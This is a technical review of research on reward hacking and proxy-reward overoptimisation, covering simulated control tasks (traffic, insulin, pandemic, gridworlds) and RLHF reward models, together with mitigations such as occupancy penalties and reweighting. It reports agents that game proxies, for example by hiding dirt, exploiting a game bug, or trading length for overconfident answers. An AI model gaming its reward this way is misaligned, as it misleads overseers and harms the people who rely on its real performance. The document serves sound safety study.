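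Agents trained with DQN, which also learns from stored experience, chose the correct goal in both mazes. Their store held 100,000 steps, including many from earlier policies that had taken other routes. With a store of only 10,000 steps, performance in the icy maze fell as it had with PPO. Having the agents continue to choose 10% of their actions at random prevented this drop.

Replacing 20% of actions with random ones also protected the PPO agents in this maze, but random actions during training were not enough in another task, probably because they seldom took the agent to the door without the key. In that task, the agent always started near a key, collected it and then opened a door at the other end of a corridor. It learned to treat being near the door as a sign that it already had the key, so it failed when the researchers started it near the door.

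The environments are deliberately simple, and Suau and colleagues don't estimate how common the effect is in realistic ones. But the experiments show that a safety test has to place the agent in situations its policy normally avoids, even if the environment will stay the same.

### Testing a fixed policy at different correlations

No published study appears to take a fixed policy, lower the test-time correlation in steps from high to zero, and report value and safety separately. If only the mix of ordinary and distinguishing levels changes, two measurements would be enough. A fixed policy's average return is then a straight line between its return on ordinary levels and its return on distinguishing ones:

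$$V(\beta)=(1-\beta)\,V_{\text{ordinary}}+\beta\,V_{\text{distinguishing}}.$$

The policy's rate of harmful outcomes follows a line of the same form, but the two lines can have very different slopes. For example, average return might fall by 10% while the crash rate rises fiftyfold. Existing experiments supply some of the necessary measurements, but none supplies them all.

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Of Chains and Gains*, come closest to varying the correlation for a fixed policy. They used reinforcement learning to train a model to rate the quality of images, rewarding ratings close to people's average opinion. They also added to each prompt a short text unrelated to the image's real origin. In about 90% of training examples, one version of the text accompanied the better images and another accompanied the worse ones.

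The researchers then tested the trained models with the texts paired as in training, shuffled at random, reversed or removed. The table gives the rank correlation between the models' ratings and people's opinions. Control models, trained with shuffled texts, scored between 0.81 and 0.83 in all four tests.

| Added text | As in training | Shuffled | Reversed | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image comes from a good or bad source | 0.88 | 0.55 | −0.03 | 0.78 |
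| Preliminary rating of 4.5 or 1.5 | 0.88 | 0.52 | −0.01 | 0.76 |
| Neutral sentence, repeated or not | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Letter A or B | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.82 |

Shuffling the texts makes them uncorrelated with quality. A model that had learned to rely on the description of the source did much worse with shuffled descriptions than with none, because it kept adjusting its ratings to text that no longer carried any information. An uncorrelated cue therefore does almost no harm unless the policy depends on it, as the letters A and B show. The experiment measures only accuracy, so it provides no evidence about safety.

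*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) measured safety directly, but did not vary the correlation between a proxy and the true objective. It tested eight algorithms designed to obey safety limits while controlling simulated patients' blood sugar. Policies that kept within the limits in training often broke them on new patients. For two of the strongest algorithms, adding a filter that predicted the effects of each action and blocked unsafe ones increased the time blood sugar stayed in the healthy range by 13–14%.

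A robot study allows a rough comparison at zero correlation. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained robot-control models, without reinforcement learning, to imitate demonstrations of two tasks. During training, each task had its own camera angle. In the test, they paired the instruction for one task with the camera angle of the other, and recorded both successes and attempts at the wrong task.

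| Model | Success, angles as in training | Success, angles swapped | Attempted wrong task, angles swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 70% | 0% | 99% |
| SmolVLA | 62% | 10% | 0% |

Swapping the angles reverses the correlation. If the angle were instead unrelated to the instruction, half the trials would have the usual pairing and half the swapped one. π0 would then succeed in about 35% of trials and SmolVLA in about 36%. But π0 would attempt the wrong task in about half the trials, while SmolVLA would almost never do so if it also followed the instruction in the usual pairing. If the wrong task were dangerous, π0 would be much less safe than SmolVLA despite succeeding about as often.

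## Experiments in which optimisation breaks the correlation in simulated control tasks

In a simulated control task, researchers can keep the environment fixed and watch what a policy does as it gets better at earning proxy reward. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) uses a grid of 25 cells with one bin and four pieces of dirt. A robot can cover dirt with a rug or carry it to the bin one piece at a time. The proxy reward is the number of cells, excluding the bin's, that look clean to a cheap sensor, so its maximum is 24. The true reward is the number of pieces that reach the bin.

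Osei first wrote two policies by hand and ran each for 40 steps on 20 random layouts.

| Policy | Final proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Covers the dirt | 24.0 | 0.0 |
| Carries the dirt to the bin | 23.9 | 3.6 |

The two policies score almost the same on the proxy, and covering dirt is quicker. Picking up a piece also makes its cell look clean at once, but the robot then has to visit the bin before it can pick up another. Osei trained a neural network on the proxy using a single layout. The final policy scored 23 on the proxy, covered two pieces of dirt and delivered none.

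Each cell that newly looks clean has one of three explanations, so an exact identity holds for every run:

$$\text{rise in proxy}=\text{pieces delivered}+\text{pieces covered}+\text{pieces still held at the end}.$$

Osei trained another agent with a penalty on the last two terms. This agent covered no dirt and delivered two of the four pieces. The paper describes its final policy as free of abandoned dirt but reports a cost of 1 in a run without covering, so the robot must have ended the run holding a piece. Demonstrations of honest cleaning made up half of this agent's training data, and it trained for longer, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of the penalty alone. Writing such a penalty requires knowing every way to fool the sensor, which is feasible on a small grid but rarely in a realistic task.

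### Nine proxies and increasingly capable agents

Pan and colleagues did the founding study of how reward hacking depends on an agent's capability. They built nine faulty proxies across four environments: a traffic simulation, the insulin simulator, a simulated pandemic in a city based on Austin, Texas, and the Atari game Riverraid, in which a plane flies over a river and shoots enemies. They mainly measured capability by the size of the policy's neural network, which they varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000. The table shows how true reward changed as capability increased.

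| Task | Fault in the proxy | Did true reward fall? | Was the fall abrupt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too little weight on acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Too little weight on lane changes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Too little weight on health | No | No |
| Pandemic | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
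| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | No | No |
| Insulin | Medical risk replaces cost | Yes | No |

True reward fell for five of the nine proxies, abruptly for four of them. It fell for one of the four proxies with wrong weights and for three of the four that measured the wrong things. Nine cases are too few to establish a general pattern.

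Pan and colleagues call the abrupt falls *phase transitions*, because the policy's behaviour changed qualitatively at a certain network size. At the motorway junction, the cars stopped merging once the network reached that size. In the pandemic task, policies with larger networks imposed restrictions much earlier than those with smaller ones. This kept both intensive care use and the average level of restrictions low, so these policies did well on health and the economy. They lost true reward because strict rules are politically damaging when the public sees few signs of illness.

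An abrupt fall in true reward is hard to predict from smaller models, because there may be no warning trend before it. The experiments can't show exactly how sudden these falls were, since a drop between two neighbouring network sizes might look gradual if the researchers had tested sizes in between.

They also varied capability in three other ways:

- Longer training in Riverraid, with too little weight on smooth movement, first raised true reward and then lowered it. Larger networks had caused no such fall with this type of proxy.
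- Finer control of acceleration in traffic left proxy reward roughly constant but lowered true reward.
- More infection testing, which gave the pandemic policy better information, also left proxy reward about the same and slightly lowered true reward.

In the last two cases, designers who monitored only the proxy would have seen nothing unusual. A proxy that remains safe as networks get larger can still be unsafe under another kind of improvement, so testing a range of network sizes isn't enough.

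### Why the measured correlations stayed positive

Pan and colleagues checked whether their proxies had been poor from the start. For a given network size, they took one copy of the policy from the first 1% of training and another from the point where proxy reward was highest. They calculated the correlation between proxy and true reward over 30 complete runs of each copy.

In most cases the correlation was strongly positive early in training and lower but still high at the later point, even where true reward had fallen. The one exception was the negative correlation already mentioned, when average speed was the proxy at the junction. The size of the correlation was still somewhat informative, since the most highly correlated pairs of rewards showed no reward hacking and negatively correlated pairs showed the most.

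True reward can fall from one policy to another even when the proxy and true reward are positively correlated, because the correlation is measured across runs of the same policy. In this invented example, each policy has three runs.

| Policy | Proxy rewards | True rewards | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1, 2, 3 | 11, 12, 13 | 1 |
| Late | 11, 12, 13 | 1, 2, 3 | 1 |

The correlation is perfect both times, but average true reward falls from 12 to 2. Over all six runs together, the correlation is −0.95. Runs of a single policy differ partly by chance, such as how heavy the traffic is, and a lucky run may well score higher on both rewards. Designers who check a trained policy by correlating its own runs can therefore find a high correlation even when the policy has already done damage. They also need to compare its average true reward with the reference policy's.

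### A proxy that improved with optimisation

One of the Riverraid proxies looks badly wrong but caused no fall in true reward. It rewarded the plane for surviving longer and shooting less, while the true reward was the game score, which rises when the plane destroys enemies. Larger networks usually flew more skilfully. They shot less, but their scores rose because they survived much longer and passed more checkpoints, which also earn points.

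Survival helped both objectives, and the better policies relied on it. In the earlier crop and soil model, by contrast, the proxy and the omitted attribute compete for the same resources. Some Riverraid agents still found a damaging shortcut. They triggered a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game clock kept running, which earned them a high proxy reward for surviving without shooting. A proxy that is well aligned under a simulator's intended rules can still fail because of a bug in the simulator's code.

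### How much optimisation cost, and how much a penalty recovered

Laidlaw and colleagues reused the traffic, pandemic and insulin simulators and added the grid where a robot waters tomatoes. Their reference policies for the three simulators imitated existing behaviour. For example, the insulin policy copied a standard automatic controller, and the pandemic policy a mixture of real government strategies and hand-written ones. The proxy and true rewards were positively correlated under every reference policy.

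They then optimised each proxy without a penalty and with each of two kinds of penalty for departing from the reference policy. The penalty on *actions* compares the probabilities that the optimised and reference policies give to each action in the same state. The penalty on *visits* compares how often the two policies reach each state-action pair. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs. Both penalties use the chi-squared divergence, at the strength that worked best.

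| Task | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy, penalty on actions | Proxy, penalty on visits | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, reward hacking occurred in all four tasks. In the insulin task, the reference policy had a value gap of about 29,000 if we treat the policy trained on true reward as the best available. Optimising the proxy without a penalty raised the gap to about 556,000, while adding a penalty on visits reduced it to about 4,000.

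The penalty on visits closed 84% of the gap between the reference policy and the policy trained on true reward in traffic and 86% in insulin control, but only 11% in the pandemic task. The pandemic proxy leaves out political cost, and staying near the reference policy can't supply that missing information. In the tomato grid, the penalised policy beat the one trained on true reward, so that training run can't have found the best policy, and the true value gaps in this task are larger than those in the table. When Liu and colleagues reran the method on this grid, the final policy's proxy and true rewards were both 9.10, so the robot had stopped exploiting the sprinkler.

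### Why small changes in actions lead to very different states

The penalty on actions prevented the worst outcomes, but in the pandemic and insulin tasks it produced no improvement on the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues show an insulin policy that stayed close to the reference policy's action probabilities but tended to give slightly less insulin, because the proxy penalised insulin use. The policy makes a decision every five minutes, and the effects on blood sugar accumulate, so typical levels ended up far outside the healthy range.

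A simplified example gives the size of this effect. Suppose a patient starts in a stable condition, and at each step the policy has a probability $p$ of making an error that leaves blood sugar permanently high. The share of discounted time the patient spends in the stable condition is

$$\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma(1-p)}.$$

The next table compares a reference policy with a cheaper policy that makes the error twice as often. The KL column measures how much the policies' action probabilities differ in the stable state, and the last column measures how much the policies differ in the conditions the patient spends time in.

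| γ | Error rate, reference | Error rate, cheaper | Stable time, reference | Stable time, cheaper | KL, actions | Chi-squared, conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 2% | 50% | 34% | 0.0039 | 0.11 |
| 0.999 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 50% | 33% | 0.0004 | 0.11 |

In the second row, the difference in actions is ten times smaller, but the patient loses just as much stable time. A penalty on actions therefore shrinks towards zero while the harm stays the same. Laidlaw and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that a very broad class of penalties on action probabilities cannot guarantee an improvement in true reward at any scale. For each such penalty, there is an environment where some policy beats the reference policy on the penalised proxy but earns less true reward. The two kinds of penalty are the same when an episode consists of a single action, as when a language model writes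 one complete answer.

Pan and colleagues found similar results when they tried to detect reward-hacking policies by measuring how far their actions differed from those of a trusted policy. For the junction with average speed as the proxy, the average difference was larger for the hacking policy than for the acceptable one in only 53% to 55% of pairs, when guessing would achieve 50%. A detector based on the range of differences over a run reached 71%. These figures are rough because the comparison covered only 23 policies, but an average over actions clearly missed much of what was wrong with the hacking policies.

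### The penalty in practice

The penalty on visits depends on the ratio $L(s,a)$ from the earlier bounds. Laidlaw and colleagues apply the penalty with a method called Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization, or ORPO, which repeats four steps:

1. Collect runs from the current policy and from the reference policy.
2. Update the estimate of $L$ by training the network that distinguishes the two policies, called the *discriminator*.
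3. Replace the proxy reward of each pair with

$$\tilde R(s,a)-\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{\chi^2}}\,L(s,a).$$

4. Update the policy to earn more of this adjusted reward.

A state-action pair that the policy visits 50 times as often as the reference policy therefore incurs 50 times the penalty of one that both visit equally often. These visit ratios can grow large enough to crash training, so Laidlaw and colleagues cap the penalty. The cap limits the penalty in the states where the reference policy gives the least information, but making the cap ten times larger or smaller changed the results little.

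Performance was much more sensitive to the penalty's strength $\lambda$. In traffic, a strength of 0.00004 gave a true reward of −1.15 thousand, while 0.00001 gave −54.35 thousand, almost as bad as no penalty. At 0.00002 the median was −1.35 thousand, but the standard deviation was about 30 thousand, so the policy could be good or disastrous depending only on the random seed. In insulin control, true reward changed more gradually, from −164 thousand at a strength of 0.0005 to −47.5 thousand at 0.01. It then fell to −113 thousand at 0.05, below the reference policy's reward. In theory a stronger penalty should bring the policy closer to the reference policy, so errors in the estimated ratios are a likely cause of this drop.

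Laidlaw and colleagues picked the best strength for the table by looking at true reward, which designers usually can't do. Their bound suggests $\lambda=\sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{1-r^2}$ instead. In traffic, insulin control and the tomato grid, the best strength was only a fifth of $\sigma_{\tilde R}$, a value the formula gives only at a correlation of 0.98. If the real correlations were lower, the formula would have set a higher strength than these tasks required, as expected of a rule that guards against the worst case.

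### Training for one correlation and testing at others

Liu and colleagues trained policies in the same environments with the max-min objective, which requires designers to assume a value of $r$. In two tasks, they then calculated the worst-case true reward of policies trained for one value of $r$ at other values. The table shows the results for the tomato grid, in standard deviations from the reference policy's average. The last column gives the reward for watering tomatoes in ordinary units, in which the reference policy earns 5.96.

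| Assumed r in training | Worst case at r = 0.1 | At r = 0.4 | At r = 0.7 | At r = 0.9 | Actual true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1.34 | −1.12 | −0.74 | −0.27 | 0.13 |
| 0.4 | −1.66 | −1.37 | −0.70 | −0.05 | 8.24 |
| 0.7 | −2.10 | −1.82 | −1.33 | −0.66 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | −9.10 | −8.92 | −7.60 | −5.49 | 0.37 |

In the traffic task, Liu and colleagues compared policies trained for correlations of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9. The policy trained for 0.3 had by far the best worst-case score at every test correlation. Even at 0.9, it scored −22, while the other two scored −1,350 and −9,330.

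They explain that a policy trained for a very low correlation guards against implausible true rewards and performs poorly in general, while one trained for a high correlation relies too heavily on the proxy. When the correlation is unknown, they recommend starting with a moderate value, and they consider 0.3 to 0.4 the most robust in these two tasks. The tomato results only partly support this, since the policy trained for 0.1 had a better worst case at two of the four test correlations, though its actual true reward was close to zero.

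The recommendation fails in the other two control tasks. The next table shows actual true reward for policies trained with different assumed correlations.

| Assumed r | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) | Tomato grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −1,004 | −12.01 | −79.7 | 5.96 |
| 0.1 | −1,428 | −18.48 | −169.3 | 0.13 |
| 0.3 | −750 | −19.27 | −118.3 | 7.68 |
| 0.4 | −733 | −19.21 | −113.5 | 8.24 |
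| 0.5 | −1,034 | −13.75 | −125.1 | 7.38 |
| 0.7 | −1,399 | −11.01 | −51.7 | 0.16 |
| 0.8 | −1,359 | −11.20 | −33.3 | 1.02 |
| 0.9 | −1,337 | −11.05 | −48.2 | 0.37 |

Policies trained with an assumed correlation of 0.3 or 0.4 outperformed the reference policy in traffic and on the tomato grid. The same values led to reward hacking in the other two tasks, where values from 0.7 to 0.9 worked best. Designers who followed the advice without checking true reward would have harmed the simulated patient.

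Caution alone can't explain the poor results at low assumed correlations. At a low $r$, the max-min objective mostly rewards staying close to the reference policy, so a policy that maximised this objective would earn about as much as the reference policy does. The drop to 0.13 on the tomato grid therefore suggests that training failed to find such a policy. Training on that grid started from a random policy, but the same problem occurred in the other three tasks, where training started from a copy of the reference policy.

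The worst-case figures support this reading. The reference policy's worst case is zero on this scale, but every worst case in the tomato and traffic results is negative. The new policies had better worst cases than ORPO's, but none of them was guaranteed to improve on the reference policy.

The traffic figures also conflict with the formula derived earlier, which implies that a fixed policy's worst case rises at an increasing rate with $r$. The reported worst case of the policy trained for $r=0.3$ rises most steeply at the start, from −2,795 at $r=0.1$ to −268 at $r=0.3$, and then levels off. These numbers depend on the discriminator's estimates in rare states, so the ranking of the policies is probably more reliable than the size of the differences.

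### Better estimates and known features

Liu and colleagues suspected that ORPO's discriminator received too little training, and tested a version with much more. In traffic, this cut the share of time that the policy spent in state-action pairs the reference policy never visited from 0.038% to 0.018%. On the tomato grid, the share fell by almost nine tenths. But true reward also fell, from −666 to −799 in traffic and from 9.10 to 7.96 on the grid. A more accurate penalty makes a policy safer against unknown true rewards, but may lower its score under the particular true reward used in the experiment. The extra discriminator training also raised the training time for insulin control from about 7 hours to 37.

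Liu and colleagues' second method, which assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, did guarantee an improvement on the reference policy in two tasks. Assuming that the true reward uses the same features as the proxy, the method's worst case was 0.20 standard deviations above the reference policy in traffic and 0.65 above it in the pandemic. When they used the features of the actual true reward, including commute time and political cost, the worst cases fell to −0.12 and −0.17. The guarantee disappeared because the proxy's features omitted some of these, although the policies still did better than the reference policy under the actual true reward.

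The researchers also tested fixed policies at a range of correlations. For each value of $r$, they drew 1,000 sets of feature weights and scored the policies by each resulting reward. As the correlation fell, the policies' average rewards moved closer together and the results became more variable. The range derived earlier predicts both effects. The experiment comes close to a direct test of how falling correlation affects a fixed policy. However, the researchers reported only value, and they lowered the correlation by replacing the true reward, not by changing the situation.

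### Which results concern safety

Insulin control is the only task here in which a loss of true reward is clearly a loss of safety, and only in Laidlaw and colleagues' version, where true reward measures health. True reward fell from −72.6 thousand to −599.0 thousand, a safety gap of about 526,000 points of simulated risk. This figure is an average, so the number of dangerous episodes could have risen more or less sharply than the average risk.

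The other tasks mainly measure value. The traffic reward depends on commute time and smooth driving, and neither study reports collisions. The pandemic reward combines infections with economic and political costs, so a lower total doesn't show whether more people fell ill. In the two grid tasks, the damage is dry plants and dirt left on the floor.

These simulations are good evidence that ordinary training algorithms can find harmful policies without any prompting. Researchers can also see how this happens, because they can inspect every state the policy visits. The simulations provide little evidence of how often it happens in practice, because Pan and colleagues designed their proxies to be faulty, and Laidlaw and colleagues chose training settings that made reward hacking occur without a penalty. The three larger studies also share most of their environments, so their agreement is weaker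 support than three independent results would be.

The simulations differ in how closely they resemble the world. The insulin task builds on a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved, so its model of blood sugar is fairly credible. The simulated drivers, however, follow fixed rules and never report the car blocking the ramp. Real patients and clinicians would notice many failures and step in, which might limit the damage if they acted quickly enough. They would have less reason to investigate a policy that reduced doses slightly at each step than one that stopped treatment altogether.

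## Evidence from language models trained on imperfect rewards

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers fit a reward model $\tilde R$ to people's choices between pairs of a starting model's answers. They usually assume that people prefer answer $a$ to answer $b$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\tilde R(a)-\tilde R(b))}}.$$

They then train a copy of the starting model to earn high scores. As the scores rise, the copy's answers become less like the ones people compared. This is a policy-induced shift, with the starting model as the reference policy.

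### How true reward rises and falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for the true reward. They used it to label pairs of answers, trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels, and then optimised language models against each proxy, either by best-of-N sampling or by reinforcement learning.

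True reward first rose and then fell under both methods. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the starting model, and measure true reward relative to the starting model. The curves that fitted best were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted separately for each method. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-N and at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ for reinforcement learning. True reward is back at the starting model's level at twice the peak distance for best-of-N and at 2.7 times the peak distance for reinforcement learning. Past that point the optimised model is worse than the starting model, which makes it a case of reward hacking.

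Best-of-N sampling is unlikely to push true reward back down to its starting level, because its KL divergence from the starting model is only $\ln N-(N-1)/N$. If true reward peaked at 1,000 answers per prompt, Gao and colleagues' best-of-N formula for true reward would put the return to the starting level at about 50 billion answers. They chose this formula using data up to $N=1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted results up to $N=60{,}000$. Their formula for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to the starting model, where its slope is infinite.

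Larger proxy models had smaller values of $\beta$, so true reward fell more slowly. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller model's. In the control tasks of Pan and colleagues, by contrast, larger networks sometimes caused abrupt falls in true reward, although Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes of language model.

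A KL penalty had the same effect on true reward as stopping training early. At any given KL divergence, true reward was about equal with and without the penalty, though the researchers warn that this result could depend on their training settings.

If the proxy's errors were normally distributed and independent of true reward, true reward would never fall, as shown earlier. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall to reward models that generalise badly. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model may favour length even where it no longer helps. Heavy-tailed reward errors could also cause a fall. The experiment used a reward model in place of people, so it can't capture errors in human judgements.

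Collecting fresh comparisons during training should help. If developers retrain the reward model $k$ times at equal distances, the formula predicts an extra true reward of $\beta d\ln k$. This prediction assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and that the distances are additive, and Gao and colleagues did not test the prediction.

### What later work confirmed and revised

True reward also rises and then falls under direct alignment algorithms, which train a language model on the comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements as a stand-in for true reward and found that the reinforcement learning formula fitted these models well. The formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence, but a quadratic curve in $d$ fitted about as well as the formula.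 The evidence for a rise and fall is therefore stronger than the evidence for a particular formula. Correcting the training objective for answer length did not remove the fall, and may have made it worse.

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They start by assuming that the true rewards of possible answers are independent and normal with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the KL divergence is at most $K$, a standard inequality limits the gain in true reward to $K/t+t\sigma^2/2$ for every positive $t$. Choosing $t$ to minimise this limit gives $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

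The data impose a similar limit. A set of $M$ comparisons covers at most $2M$ answers, and only a share $p$ of these are relevant to a given prompt. The gain can't exceed the expected lead of the best of these answers over the average, which grows with the square root of the logarithm of their number. Together, the two limits give

$$\text{gain}\ \le\ \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Aouad and colleagues also prove that, with suitably chosen comparisons, a proxy can achieve a gain of this order. Moving further than about $\ln(pM)$ from the starting model is then useless, but in the theory it does no harm. The proxy in their proof is the best possible estimate of true reward given the comparisons, so its errors cancel on average. True reward falls only if the proxy is worse, such as a neural network that generalises wrongly.

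To test the rule, they used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They recorded the highest true reward that best-of-N sampling reached with each proxy. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 57.1% for $M$ itself. $\ln M$ explained 99.0%, and fit slightly better than $\sqrt{\ln M}$ when the labels were noisy.

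Whichever formula is right, the returns from extra data diminish quickly. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises $\sqrt{\ln M}$ by only 40%. The larger datasets also covered more prompts, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of more comparisons from that of more varied ones.

Optimising an imperfect proxy can also leave true performance unchanged, rather than making it rise and then fall. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) describes a working system in which a revised prompt raised the pass rate from an automated judge from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision at identifying defects stayed the same, so by that measure the optimisation neither helped nor harmed.

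### Staying close to the data or correcting for the drift

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their chi-squared penalty on a language model as well as in the simulators. The learned reward correlated positively with true reward over the starting model's answers, which had an average true reward of 16.37. Optimising the learned reward without a penalty led to clear reward hacking, and true reward fell by 7.21 points to 9.16. With the chi-squared penalty, true reward rose to 16.94, a gain of only 0.57 over the starting model.

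Developers can adapt the reward model as the language model changes, instead of keeping the language model close to the data. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) note that a reward model usually can't match people's preferences everywhere, so it fits best on the kinds of answers most common in its training data. Even with unlimited comparisons of the starting model's answers, the reward model would be suited to those answers rather than to the ones the language model gives later in training.

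Their method gives more weight to comparisons of answers that the current model is now more likely to write. If $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\pi$ the current one, a comparison between answers $a$ and $b$ to prompt $s$ gets the weight

$$w=\frac{\pi(a\mid s)\,\pi(b\mid s)}{\pi_0(a\mid s)\,\pi_0(b\mid s)}.$$

If both answers have become three times as likely, the comparison gets nine times the weight. The developers retrain the reward model with these weights, continue training the language model, and repeat both steps. They need no new answers or human labels. The method performed significantly better than standard training and several alternatives on a summarisation task and a chatbot task.

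Large weights make the method less reliable. The proven upper bound on the reward model's excess error is proportional to the largest weight, and the part of the bound due to sampling shrinks only with the square root of the number of comparisons. If the largest weight is 9 instead of 1, keeping that part the same therefore requires 81 times as many comparisons.

Reweighting is much less stable for long answers. If each of an answer's 100 tokens becomes 5% more likely, the whole answer becomes over 130 times as likely, and a comparison of two such answers gets a weight above 17,000 because the two factors are multiplied. Ackermann and colleagues describe ways to make the weights less extreme, which make the estimate more stable but biased. Reweighting also can't provide information about answers missing from the data, including the rare bad answers that cause the error-regret mismatch.

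### Why a repaired reward can pass every check on a fixed set

Developers often try to remove a specific bias from a reward model, such as a preference for long answers. They then check the repaired reward on an *audit set*, a fixed collection of prompts and answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) shows that a repair can move the problem to another bias without this showing up on the audit set.

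As an invented example, suppose a reward model overrates both padded and overconfident answers, and developers correct only the padding.

| Answer | True reward | Original score | Repaired score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Padded | 0.5 | 3 | 0 |
| Overconfident | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Training with a KL penalty of strength 1 makes each answer's probability proportional to its starting probability times $e^{\text{score}}$. Starting model A gives accurate answers as often as padded ones and never gives overconfident ones. Starting model B gives 35% accurate, 35% padded and 30% overconfident answers.

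| Starting model | True return, original reward | True return, repaired reward | Overconfident, original reward | Overconfident, repaired reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0% | 0% |
| B | 0.39 | 0.31 | 39% | 67% |

The repair works for model A but makes model B worse. The audit set contains the same answers in both cases, so any score computed from it is also the same.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that, in general, no score based only on the audit set can distinguish a successful repair from one that shifts the bias or removes something valuable, even if developers know the true reward of every audited answer. Their proof keeps the audit set fixed and varies the starting model. Developers would therefore learn more by auditing the starting model's own answers, but a limited sample would still contain few of the rare answers that training can make common.

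They also prove that developers can tell these outcomes apart by comparing models trained before and after the repair. This follows almost directly from their definitions. In practice, the comparison requires some measure of true reward and a list of biases to track, and the bias may have moved to something not on the list.

In their main experiment, Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter language model with a penalty on length. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those with above-average rewards. The table compares training without the penalty to training with the strongest penalty.

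| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Multiple-choice accuracy did not change, so a purely multiple-choice test would have missed the loss. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that optimisation shifted from length to confidence. Shorter answers leave less room for caveats and reasoning, so some of the change may have come directly from brevity.

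Lamparth and colleagues tested a published method for removing length bias on five reward models. When they pooled all prompts, the method reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. Within individual prompts, however, the four strongest reward models ended up favouring shorter answers, and for three of them this new bias was larger than the original one. The correlation within prompts is the relevant one for best-of-N sampling, which compares answers to the same prompt.

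The researchers also surveyed 30 published works on reducing such biases. None reported enough to show that it had removed a bias rather than moved it elsewhere.

### A reward for sounding like a lawyer

*Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) used GRPO to optimise a proxy that, unlike the earlier ones, contained almost no information about quality. The reward counted citations, legal terms and words, and did not depend on whether the answer was right. Sahoo and Shenk trained Qwen3-8B on 476 yes-or-no legal questions and tested it on 320 others.

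| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, share of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Questions with a properly formatted answer | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Accuracy when it answered | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Citations per response | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Words per response | 107 | 193 |

During training, Sahoo and Shenk tracked the correlation between the proxy and true reward over a moving window of 128 responses. The correlation stayed near zero and ended at −0.020, while the average proxy reward rose from about −0.5 to 1.7. The study therefore shows the effect of optimising a proxy that was already nearly uncorrelated with correctness, rather than the effect of a good proxy losing its correlation.

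The harm probably came from competition for a limited resource, as in the crop and soil model. Responses were limited to 256 tokens, but the proxy rewarded length even beyond that limit. The model was instructed to put its answer on the last line, so as responses grew, many may have been cut off before the answer. The model might also have learned not to commit to an answer. Testing it with a higher limit would distinguish between these explanations, but Sahoo and Shenk have not done this.

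How bad the outcome was depends on how much harm a missing answer does. The true reward is 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. Its average on the 320 test questions fell only from 0.10 to about 0.035, because correct answers became rarer but so did wrong ones, which fell from 40% of questions to under 4%. Users who need an answer are much worse off, but those who would have acted on a wrong one may be better off.

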